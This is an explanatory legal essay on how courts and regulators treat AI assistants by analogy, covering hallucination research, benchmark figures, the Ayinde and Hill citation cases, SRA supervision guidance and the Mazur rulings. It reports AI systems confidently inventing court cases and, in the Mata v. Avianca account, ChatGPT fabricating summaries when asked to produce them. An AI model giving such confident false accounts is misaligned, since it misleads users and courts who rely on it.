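# Legal analogies for AI assistants: where trainee, tool, agent and product fail

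## What a legal analogy does, and the five traits it is tested against

An AI assistant answers questions or carries out tasks for a user. It is built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. When an assistant causes a loss, someone has to be held responsible, but few countries have rules written for this. Courts and regulators therefore mostly reason by legal analogy, treating the assistant as something familiar so that the rules for that thing apply. The analogies tried so far are trainee, tool, legal agent, product and separate person, the last without success.

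The choice of analogy can affect who pays for an assistant's mistake. In an invented example, a company that advises tenants puts an assistant on its website, which makes it the deployer. Another company, the developer, built the assistant. A tenant asks how long she has to appeal against a rent decision, and the assistant tells her 28 days. The limit is actually 14. She files on day 20, the tribunal rejects her appeal because it is late, and she is £4,000 worse off.

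If the judge calls the assistant a trainee, the judge then looks for the adviser who should have checked its work, and the company pays because nobody did. If the assistant is a tool, responsibility falls on its user, who could be either the company, which used it to serve customers, or the tenant, who typed the question. If the tenant counts as the user, she may have to bear the loss herself, as a person who relies on a bad calculator normally does. If the assistant is a legal agent, its answer counts as the company's own, and the company may be bound by it even if all its staff were careful. If the assistant is a product, the tenant can bring the claim against the developer, and the question becomes whether the assistant was defective. The tenant may still lose, since product law in many countries compensates injury and damaged property far more readily than lost money.

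### Four legal terms

A legal person is a human being or a body, such as a company, that can hold rights, owe duties, own property and be sued. Companies are the standard non-human example. In 1819 the US Supreme Court called the corporation an "artificial being" that is invisible, intangible and exists only in law. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that current US law treats an AI system as property, which holds no rights, owes no duties and so incurs no liability of its own. Idaho and Utah have also ruled out AI personhood by statute. Any liability for harm an AI assistant causes must therefore fall on a person or company connected to it.

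A legal agent is a person with authority to act for another, the principal, and to bind them. A buyer who signs a supply contract for a shop's owner binds the owner, provided the contract falls within the authority that the owner gave or appeared to give. In the AI industry, an agent is an AI assistant that takes actions, such as browsing or buying, as well as producing text. Whether an AI agent can also serve as a legal agent is an open legal question that the shared name does not settle.

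Vicarious liability makes an employer or principal liable for wrongs done by those who work for it. The employer need not have done anything wrong itself, but the worker must have done wrong in the course of the job. That requirement is awkward to apply when the "worker" is software that owes nobody a duty.

Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product. It is often strict, so the injured person has to prove the defect and the harm but not that anyone was careless. The American Law Institute's summary of the US rules, which Mukherjee and Chang cite, centers on "tangible personal property", a phrase that fits physical goods better than chatbots.

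### How a comparison carries a rule

Each analogy brings with it a legal rule that judges and legislators made with a certain kind of person or thing in mind. Supervisors have a duty to check trainees because checking works on trainees, who tend to show when they are unsure, usually improve when corrected, and have careers to protect. The user of a tool bears the loss because the tool does what the user makes it do and the user can generally see when it is blunt. A legal agent binds a principal who chose and instructed the agent and can dismiss or sue them. A manufacturer pays for defects present when the product left the factory, and can redesign the product or spread the cost over its price.

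A rule can still make sense when one of these assumptions fails. A duty to check the work makes sense even if the worker doesn't learn from mistakes, but the expectation that the work will need less checking next year depends on that learning. So the useful test of an analogy is whether the particular assumption behind the rule holds for the question the court has to decide, which is narrower than whether an assistant "really is" a trainee or a tool.

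Mukherjee and Chang's *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that writers on copyright, patents and liability treat AI either as a predictable tool or as an independent actor with its own purposes, while current systems take their goals from a user and choose many of the means themselves. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the software, and the user can reply that the request was lawful and general. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the software's autonomy can shield the people around it from liability. They argue from legal doctrine and a hypothetical case, not from court decisions, so their conclusion is a prediction about what courts might do.

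Courts and regulators have already used comparisons to decide how to treat older technologies. *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2016) collects several examples. US government lawyers argued that an email is like a postcard, which anyone along the route can read, and unlike a sealed letter. Some courts agreed and gave email less protection against searches. The US Food and Drug Administration likened surgical robots to laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, which sped up their approval. Later incident reports indicated that the robots can go wrong in ways that keyhole surgery generally does not.

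Calo discusses a 1987 case in which a Maryland appeals court had to decide whether the singing mechanical puppets at a Chuck E. Cheese restaurant gave a "performance", because the state taxed food served alongside one. The judges compared the puppets to an embellished jukebox and found no performance. (A later ruling overturned the decision on other grounds.) The comparison was accurate because the puppets could not depart from their programme, but it would be a poor guide to a system that composes each reply afresh.

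Calo also searched case summaries for the word "robot" and found that judges use it with surprising consistency to mean a person without a will. In *Frye v. Baskin* (1950), a girl who could not drive crashed a Jeep while following a boy's directions. The court likened her to a robot and said that any negligence was his. This comparison moves responsibility from the person who acts to the person in control. Calo worries that judges will apply the same picture to actual robots, some of which now behave in ways their programmers did not foresee. Richards and Smart (2016), in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, warn against the opposite mistake, the "Android Fallacy" of treating robots as "just like people", and argue that courts should think of them as tools. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because software can surprise its makers without resembling a person in any way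 that matters to a court.

The best-known experiment on how metaphors sway opinion, which Calo describes, comes from the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. They gave 485 people an account of rising crime in an imaginary city and varied the metaphor. When the account called crime a virus, 56% of the recommendations were for more enforcement and the rest were for social reform; when it called crime a wild beast, 74% were for enforcement. The metaphor shifted opinion a good deal, though most recommendations were for enforcement under both metaphors, as Matthijs Maas points out in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI. Judges should be harder to sway than these subjects, because the parties before them usually argue for rival comparisons.

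Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, from "black box" to "slave", and traces their influence through five stages: what engineers build, what scholars study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame them, and what legislatures and courts do. In one of the examples, the analogy affects who is liable for a chatbot's output. Section 230, a US statute, shields online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot that counts as a kind of search engine might share some of that protection, but if it counts as a provider of content, its developer is responsible for what it produces. Maas argues that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. It can still mislead by missing a key trait of the technology or by suggesting one the technology lacks.

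The familiar legal analogies for AI assistants fail mainly because of five traits: confident fabrication, limited memory, an inability to be sanctioned, uneven competence, and faults shared between copies.

### Confident fabrication

A confident fabrication, usually called a hallucination, is a false statement given with no sign of doubt, such as an invented court case. The 28-day answer is an example. Its tone did as much harm as its content, because "probably 28 days, but check with the tribunal" would have sent the tenant to the right page in time.

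Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student in a hard exam. A model first learns from text what plausible statements look like, and they argue that where nothing in the text separates a true statement from a false one of the same shape (14 days or 28), some errors are statistically bound to follow. Scoring then encourages the model to keep guessing, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing is the better choice however small *p* is. If a wrong answer lost a point, the expected score would be *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and guessing would be better only when the model was more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main existing tests rescored, and think that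 extra tests for hallucination will not be enough.

Human ratings add to the problem. Developers commonly refine a model using people's ratings of its answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. Training then reinforces a confident tone whether or not the facts are right. The same paper reports that models overestimate their chances of being correct. This limits the benefit of better scoring, because penalizing wrong guesses only helps a model that can tell when it is guessing.

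Models also fabricate most about the things that are hardest to check. A model is more likely to make something up about a concept that is rare in its training text, such as the time limit of a minor tribunal. This finding is well established, and *PhantomBench* (2026) singles it out as a concern for law and healthcare, where rare terms are common and users come because they lack the expertise.

The most current measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers. In November 2025 it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On difficult questions, all but three of the models tested at the launch were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the firm's "hallucination rate"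 as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

By that measure, leading models ranged from 4% to 59% in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists October figures of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were at 55% and 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

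These rates are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42 in every hundred and gives between four and five wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5's 50% rate and published net score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones) imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per hundred. Opus 5.5 therefore gave more right answers than Carbon, but also more wrong ones. Which is the better assistant depends on whether anyone will check the answers. The questions are hard by design, so mistakes on everyday matters should be rarer.

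The rate has both fallen and risen over time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test, so developers can evidently cut the rate a great deal between models. The rate then rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. The incentives have shifted only in part. In the latest version of the firm's overall ranking, announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), correct answers on this test carry 10% of the weight and not hallucinating carries 5%.

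### Limited memory

People say that an assistant "remembers" or "forgets", and the words cover three separate things.

An assistant can retain a correction during the current conversation because it works from the text exchanged so far. If the tenant objects that the limit is 14 days, the assistant will normally use 14 for the rest of the chat. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, takes in up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many assistants can also store short notes about a user and load them when that user next starts a conversation, so this tenant might hear "14 days" next month as well.

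Neither of these changes the model itself, the set of numbers that the developer fixed in training, so the assistant may well tell the next tenant 28 days again. The advice company can fix this on its own website by adding the right time limit to the instructions or documents that the assistant reads before every reply, but someone there has to notice the error first. The developer can train a new version, perhaps partly on stored conversations, but one tenant's objection would be a tiny part of them. A human trainee whom a client has corrected in public can learn from the correction without either step.

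The provider may keep a record of a conversation long after the assistant has lost all access to it, so a user who assumes the conversation is secret because the assistant has forgotten it can be badly wrong.

### No capacity to be sanctioned

A sanction is a penalty meant to change behaviour, such as a fine, a damages award or the loss of a licence. An assistant has no assets, licence, career or liberty to lose. A developer can retrain or withdraw it, and that may well stop the fault, but the prospect of withdrawal does not give the assistant a reason to take care the way the prospect of being struck off gives a solicitor one.

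Mukherjee and Chang recall two earlier kinds of difficult defendant, companies and Roman slaves. A company cannot be imprisoned, and scholars still argue over whether fines adequately punish or deter companies, but a company owns assets and has managers who want to keep them. Roman slaves had no legal personality, but they could trade with a fund called the *peculium*. Creditors could claim against the master up to the fund's value, or for the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal. An AI assistant has no such fund unless a person or company provides one. Any sanction therefore has to fall on someone else, and it will improve the assistant's answers only if that person or company can change them.

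### Uneven competence and shared faults

When a person succeeds at a hard task, that is decent evidence that they can do easier, related ones. A supervisor who has seen a trainee draft a difficult contract does not usually worry about whether the trainee can copy a date. An assistant's success at a hard task is much weaker evidence of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra came second among all the models in Artificial Analysis' test of research-level physics, yet on more than half of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, it failed at the easier task of saying "I don't know".

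Models' abilities also differ between fields, though less sharply. Lee's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Both of Astra's scores are strong, so we can infer little about easy tasks from the gap between them. An update can also make a model worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor in Artificial Analysis' overall index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about computer code, where it had become more likely to leave out key facts. A deployer who had tested the old version thoroughly would have learned little about that weakness in the new one.

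Shared faults can harm many people at once. A careless trainee harms the clients of one office, but every copy of a model has the same strengths and gaps, so an error about a time limit can surface on the same day wherever a business has deployed that model, affecting thousands of people who have no way to compare the answers they received. Replies vary somewhat between runs, so not every copy will err every time, but all copies share the tendency. Asking a second copy to check the first is therefore a weaker safeguard than asking a second colleague. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI describes a related risk, that errors in a general model carry over into the specialised models others build on it. Shared faults have one advantage over human error, which is that when the developer finds and corrects one, the correction can reach every copy at once.

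## The trainee: Ayinde v Haringey and the duty to check

On 6 June 2025, the English High Court ruled in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* on two disputes in which lawyers had relied on past cases that did not exist. In explaining who was responsible, the two judges compared legal research done with AI to the work of a trainee. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales now cites the ruling when it warns the profession about AI.

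Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson sat as a Divisional Court, a High Court bench of two or more judges. They were using the court's power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe it, not deciding who should win either dispute.

### The two cases

Frederick Ayinde wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority for housing. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, took on his claim and instructed a barrister, Sarah Forey, who wrote the legal grounds. Forey cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to provide accommodation during a review, when the Act only permits them to.

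In February 2025 the council's solicitor told the law centre that he could not find the cases. A paralegal at the centre asked Forey for copies several times but never received them. Forey instead drafted a reply that referred to "cosmetic errors". The centre's solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, approved it after asking only for "me" and "I" to be changed to "we".

Forey denied using AI for her research, and the judges never established where the cases came from. She said she might have taken account of AI-generated summaries among her search results without realising what they were. The judges thought she had either cited false cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it.

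AI use is clearer in the other case. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million. He did legal research himself with public AI tools, legal search engines and websites, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, put the results before the court without checking them. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them or did not support the point they were cited for. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was dealing with the application. The Divisional Court remarked that a deliberate deception of that kind "was always going to fail", and accepted that Hussain had not known the citations were false.

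In both cases several people handled the false material. The law centre relied on its barrister and had no practice of checking the cases that barristers cited. Hussain relied on his client, who relied on the software. A barrister had also read Al-Haroun's papers and advised against the application, but had not pointed out that the citations were false.

An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The Divisional Court found that Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, but decided not to start them. She was very junior, and proceedings against her alone would not have let the court examine the people who had trained and supervised her. The judges referred her to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and warned that their leniency was not a precedent. They referred Amadigwe and Hussain to the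 Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. They found the paralegal blameless and did not refer the barrister in Al-Haroun's case.

Forey was still a pupil barrister, in the supervised training that comes before full practice, when the costs application came to court. She said nobody had checked her written work. Her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision, and the judges left the question to the regulator. The ruling that compares AI to a trainee is therefore, in part, about a real trainee who may have been poorly supervised.

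### A comparison about the lawyer's duty

The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports or the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty. The court called this "no different from" the responsibility of lawyers who rely on research by a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister, or on information from an internet search.

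A trainee and an internet search have almost nothing in common except that a lawyer is responsible for whatever he or she takes from either, so the comparison establishes the lawyer's duty but not what kind of thing the assistant is. The law firm Burges Salmon similarly reads *Ayinde* as a case about the conduct of people who use AI. Elsewhere in the ruling, the judges call AI a tool and say that freely available chatbots "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". A supervisor who thought a trainee incapable of reliable research would stop assigning it. Sharp has since said that language models "do not reason as lawyers or judges reason", according to Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence*.

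The comparison with a trainee works well for the duty to check. The duty is the same whatever the source of the error, so a court need not establish that anyone used AI. The judge who first dealt with Forey could not tell whether she had used it, but still found her conduct improper. Lawyers can also perform the duty cheaply, since the National Archives' website is free to search. The duty also applies to a solicitor like Hussain, who may never have used a chatbot.

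The judges also did not accept that a lawyer should be excused because the underlying law was right. Forey argued that genuine cases supported the principles for which she had cited false ones, and her side compared her mistake to putting the wrong label on a tin that holds the right product. The judges replied that this missed the point, because a court relies on lawyers to put forward only what they can properly support, and it cannot do so if it has to check every citation itself.

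### The American version

American lawyers have much the same duty under rules on supervision. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that most states have adopted with changes. Model Rule 5.3 requires a lawyer who supervises nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors, to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" in the rule's title to "assistance", which more easily covers software.

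In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the ABA applied its existing rules to generative AI. It advised managers to set clear policies on the technology and train their staff, and lawyers to match the amount of checking to the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read every one if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The ABA is stricter about court filings and expects lawyers to review the output, including the citations. The opinion is only advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

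A federal court in California went further in *Hill v. Workday*, decided on 28 April 2026. Anthony Hill, a former lawyer at the software company Workday, was suing it for discrimination when his lawyers at the time filed a brief with an AI-fabricated citation. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang had admonished the junior lawyer, Katherine Cervantes, in September 2025. He then fined the firm's owner, Lenden Webb, $1,001. California lawyers must generally report sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, which may explain the amount. Webb also had to send the order to every lawyer and paralegal in the firm and take four hours of training, half of it on supervising junior staff. As Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) points out, the case is unusual because Kang punished Webb mainly for failing to oversee someone else.

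The order sets a demanding minimum. Berman, in *Supervisory Duties vis-à-vis “Hallucinated” Citations*, quotes Kang's view that a supervising lawyer should read and understand every pleading and check its citations. Kang also looked at the firm's "institutional culture", and held that having no policy on AI counts against a firm. Despite the training, he noted "with some lingering concern" that Webb had described no new procedure for personally checking the citations in briefs filed under his name.

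Kang applied California's Rule 5.1, which covers lawyers who supervise other lawyers, because Cervantes is a lawyer. The person supervised was therefore a lawyer with a licence to protect, and the AI was a tool she had used. *Hill* extends the duty to more senior lawyers in the firm without deciding whether anyone can supervise software.

### How the SRA treats people, and how it treats AI

The SRA revised *Effective supervision*, its detailed guidance for solicitors and firms on supervising people, after a Court of Appeal ruling in March 2026 on what solicitors may delegate to unqualified staff. It asks supervisors to know the matters in progress, check a "meaningful sample" of the work, or do both, depending on the risk. For low-risk, standardised work the sample can be small, but it should include work that the supervisee has not offered for review. For high-risk work the supervisor may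 need some awareness of every file.

A trainee needs a higher proportion of work checked than someone with a long record of doing similar work well. The SRA also expects supervisor and supervisee to talk directly, by phone or video if necessary, and wants firms to consider how they will record and share learning points. One suggestion is that a supervisor who corrects a draft should explain each change. The supervisee should flag problems early and be open about needing help.

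Two of the SRA's fictional case studies concern supervisors who check too little work. In one, a firm's junior staff do a large volume of high-risk work, and supervisors check only a few files because they have no time for more. The SRA rejects lack of time as a reason and says a firm with this business model must pay for enough supervision. In the other, a solicitor with a full caseload looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months, which the SRA also considers ineffective.

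In two short paragraphs on AI, the SRA says firms should consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work "looks like in practice", make sure a human reviews the output with professional judgement, and keep an authorised individual responsible for the service. It does not say how large a sample should be, whether a good record justifies lighter checks on an assistant, or what should replace the discussion and the learning points. Most of the instructions a firm would need to treat its assistant as a trainee are in the parts of the guidance about supervising people.

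The SRA was more specific in a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, on 17 August 2026. The notice reminds solicitors that AI has no separate legal personality and that they remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. They should be sure that every authority they cite in court documents is genuine, relevant and verifiable. Supervisors of junior colleagues may also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review. The regulator therefore wants every citation checked, which is more than it asks of a supervisor reading a trainee's routine letters.

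### Why a good sample proves so little

That stricter standard is the right one, because a spot check can easily miss a false citation. Suppose each citation an assistant supplies has an independent 2% chance of being fabricated. A brief with 30 such citations has about a 45% chance of containing at least one false one (1 − 0.98^30). If exactly one is false, a supervisor who checks five at random has a one in six chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, the supervisor would have to check 27.

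The 2% figure is hypothetical, and fabrications probably cluster in practice, because models fabricate more on obscure subjects. With clustering, more briefs would have no fabrications, but the affected briefs would have more of them.

Sampling is much more likely to catch errors when they are common. Five random checks on Al-Haroun's 45 citations would have had about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the 18 invented cases. A supervisor who samples a trainee's work usually wants to know whether the trainee is careless or out of their depth, and can learn that from a handful of files, but a court needs to know that each citation is genuine.

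Testing the assistant in advance, as in the ABA's contract example, is not enough for citations. If a firm checks 100 of an assistant's citations and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of fabrication could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 60% of briefs with 30 citations would contain a false one. The test is also weak evidence about subjects it didn't cover or the model's next version. The method suits contract summaries better, provided the client can accept an occasional error.

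### Errors that look like good work

A supervisor spots much of a trainee's bad work from signs such as a gap, a slightly wrong name or vague writing where the research ran out. Forey's five cases had none of these signs. Each had plausible parties, a reference in the right format and a summary of the ruling that suited the argument. The judges did remark on the American spelling of "emphasized" and the "somewhat formulaic" prose, but they already knew by then that the cases were false. The reference number attached to *El Gendi* was genuine, so a hurried reader who only confirmed that the number existed would have passed the case.

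Invented cases are also the easiest kind of error to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the US non-profit Free Law Project, distinguishes them from three other kinds: citing a real case for a point it does not support, citing a case that a later court has overturned, and making a weak argument that harms the client. A free online lookup can expose an invented case, but catching a misused one takes careful reading, and catching an overturned one takes a database that tracks later rulings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute can be expected to notice a weak argument.

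Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or left out strong arguments made in earlier filings. A brief with these faults can still read like ordinary legal writing and have only real citations. The check against authoritative sources that *Ayinde* requires will find some of these faults but miss the worst advice. Proper supervision of a trainee also covers the quality of the argument, so the comparison with a trainee could support a wider duty than the one the judges needed to state.

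Another way to test a trainee's work is to ask about it. When the law centre asked Forey for copies of the cases, she failed to produce any, which was the clearest sign that something was wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case that the High Court summarises in an appendix, the judge ordered a lawyer to produce cases that ChatGPT had supplied. The lawyer went back to ChatGPT, which generated summaries of them, and he filed those. Most trainees who had invented a case would find it hard to keep lying in front of a supervisor, but ChatGPT fabricated the summaries as readily as it had the cases.

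An English tax tribunal had suggested that users could reduce the risk by telling an assistant not to answer unless it was sure. The Divisional Court said this would not materially reduce the risk, and called checking against an authoritative source the "critical safeguard". Some models have since become better at declining questions they cannot answer, but a lawyer still cannot tell from the tone of a reply whether a particular citation is false. Experiments have begun to show how well people perform such checks when most of the output is right.

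### Improvement and disgrace

Checking a trainee's work also helps to train them. A supervisor who explains a correction today expects to make fewer next year, and the SRA provides for lighter checks on experienced staff. Correcting an AI assistant doesn't change the underlying model, but the firm can still act on the error by adding a checking step or connecting the assistant to a database of real cases. The learning points then become instructions to the firm's own people and systems, and somebody has to maintain those instructions when the model changes.

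Every reform in these cases applied to the lawyers. Amadigwe told his colleagues to check all citations from barristers. Hussain withdrew from litigation and promised more training, and Webb and Cervantes attended seminars on AI. None of this changed the software that produced the false citations (or, in Forey's case, may have produced them), and no developer appeared before any of the courts. The duty to check can keep fabrications out of court, but it gives developers little direct reason to build software that fabricates less.

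A lawyer who uses AI still has reason to fear disgrace. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) heard its first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings and struck a foreign-qualified lawyer off the register. He had cited non-existent cases and misstated the law, though nobody alleged that he was dishonest. The tribunal also found a separate allegation against him proved, so it is unclear what penalty the AI errors alone would have brought. Sanctioning the lawyer makes sense because the lawyer can check the work. A trainee who does the research also fears for their career and takes some care before the supervisor sees it, whereas with an AI assistant all of the caution has to come from the supervisor.

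### How often it happens

By November 2026, courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries on 28 October, up from the two or three cases he knew of in February 2025. He provisionally attributes 64% to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear.

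The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. The figure covers more than invented cases, since some of the SRA's investigations concern supervision or confidentiality. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026) describes two investigations that do concern false citations, both involving immigration solicitors in Britain. One solicitor was responsible for drafting an application that cited false or irrelevant cases, and the other had signed a claim form.

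The public prosecutor has made the same mistake. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, decided on 29 October 2026, a boy challenged the Crown Prosecution Service's (CPS) decision to keep prosecuting him over something he allegedly did at age 11. A senior prosecutor's written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, which does not exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), she compiled the record on 21 April, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor, a more senior lawyer, confirmed the decision six days later. The false case came to light only after the CPS disclosed the record to the boy's lawyers in October.

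The prosecutor said that she had meant a genuine House of Lords case from 2009. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error made no difference, because the legal principles in the record were not wrong. They did not say how the citation got there, but the Guardian understands that it came from an AI answer in an internet search. Rose (2026) adds in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the CPS had admitted in July to putting AI-generated cases before the same court in an extradition appeal.

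The result is consistent with *Ayinde*, where sound principles were no excuse for citing false cases. The court there was deciding whether lawyers had done their duty, while *LYC* concerned whether a decision was lawful. A false citation can be serious misconduct and still leave the decision standing, so the person on the other side may get no remedy when it is discovered.

These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Two thousand bad filings would be 2% of a hundred thousand but 0.2% of a million. A rising count also doesn't show that assistants are getting worse, because the total could rise while the share of bad filings falls. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year before. Opponents and judges also now know to look for invented cases.

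The counts also leave out an unknown number of fabrications, including those that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody has noticed. Many lower courts never publish their decisions, and Lee told the Guardian, in remarks reproduced in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg". His tracker also overcounts, since it includes suspected and disputed cases alongside confirmed ones. Lee warns against using its percentages to compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. To make that comparison, someone would have to draw a random sample of filings, find out which ones were written with AI, and check every citation in those.

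## Supervised worker or software: the Garfield law firm and the Mazur ruling

The duty to check in *Ayinde* applies to lawyers who use an assistant's research. English law also restricts who may run a lawsuit for someone else, and it is much less clear how this licensing rule for people applies to software doing their work. The question became practical in 2025, when a regulator approved a law firm that works through an AI assistant. Four months later, a judge ruled that unqualified staff could not do some of the same work, even under supervision.

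### A law firm that works through an assistant

The SRA authorised Garfield.Law in May 2025, the first purely AI-based firm it had allowed to provide regulated legal services. Businesses use Garfield's assistant to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It can draft anything from a £2 reminder letter to trial documents, but it does not argue the case at the hearing. Philip Young, a former City litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded the firm.

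The SRA set out the safeguards when it announced the approval. The assistant cannot propose case law, where the regulator sees a high risk of fabrication, and it needs the client's approval before taking each step. The firm must be able to check the quality of the assistant's work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The firm also had to monitor claims more closely during the launch phase. Named solicitors are responsible for all the assistant's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

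The bar on case law prevents the error in *Ayinde*, so nobody has to catch it later. The client's approval is a good check on the facts, because the client knows who owes what, but a weak check on the law. Young told the International Bar Association's *Future of law* that the system also combines a language model with an expert system, which follows fixed rules, to limit fabrication.

The announcement mentions no rule that a solicitor must read every document, but Young told the Law Gazette in 2025 that he personally checked all the system's outputs, which would clearly not be viable if it became widely used.

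### A ban on supervised people

The High Court case that cast doubt on this kind of work was about a human employee. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys had hired a second firm to sue two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, for about £54,000 in unpaid fees. The second firm's head of commercial litigation drafted the claim, submitted it to the court online, served later documents and instructed a barrister. He had no practising certificate, but a solicitor at the firm said he had supervised the work.

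The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six kinds of legal work for people whom a regulator has authorised or the Act exempts. One is "the conduct of litigation", which includes starting a claim and taking formal steps in it. Anyone else who conducts litigation commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. In *Julia Mazur & Ors v Charles Russell Speechlys LLP*, decided in the High Court on 16 September 2025, Mr Justice Sheldon held that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. He did not decide whether the employee in the case had conducted litigation or only supported it.

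Young replied within weeks that Garfield's software "is not a person within the meaning of the Legal Services Act" and so could not conduct litigation in the statutory sense. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* also reports his argument that a qualified solicitor checked each document before it went out. He added that 70% to 80% of letters sent before a claim lead to payment or some other resolution, and that work at that stage is not the conduct of litigation.

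Young's second argument would probably have protected a human paralegal too, because a paralegal is only supporting the solicitor if the solicitor approves every document in advance. The argument that software is not a person matters when nobody approves the document first. Several high-volume firms had approached Young because they saw his model as a way to stay viable after the ruling. The rule was meant to keep unqualified people from running litigation, but it had given firms a reason to move the work to software, which is also unqualified.

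The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, was less confident than Young. Its guidance from late 2025, quoted in Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI*, called the use of AI for key decisions "unresolved" where a person making those decisions would be conducting litigation. The Law Society added that the drafters of the 2007 Act had plainly not considered this possibility, and that nobody could be certain how a court would decide. The law firm CMS advised firms to leave decisions on strategy, issuing claims and settlement to authorised people until the regulator gave clear guidance.

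### The Court of Appeal's reversal

On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned Sheldon's ruling. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), many of whose members do litigation work without being individually authorised for it, had brought the appeal. In *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), Sir Colin Birss split the statutory phrase into two parts. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, and to "carry on" that conduct means to direct, control and be responsible for them. A clerk who issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf performs the task, but the solicitor carries on the litigation, so the clerk commits no offence.

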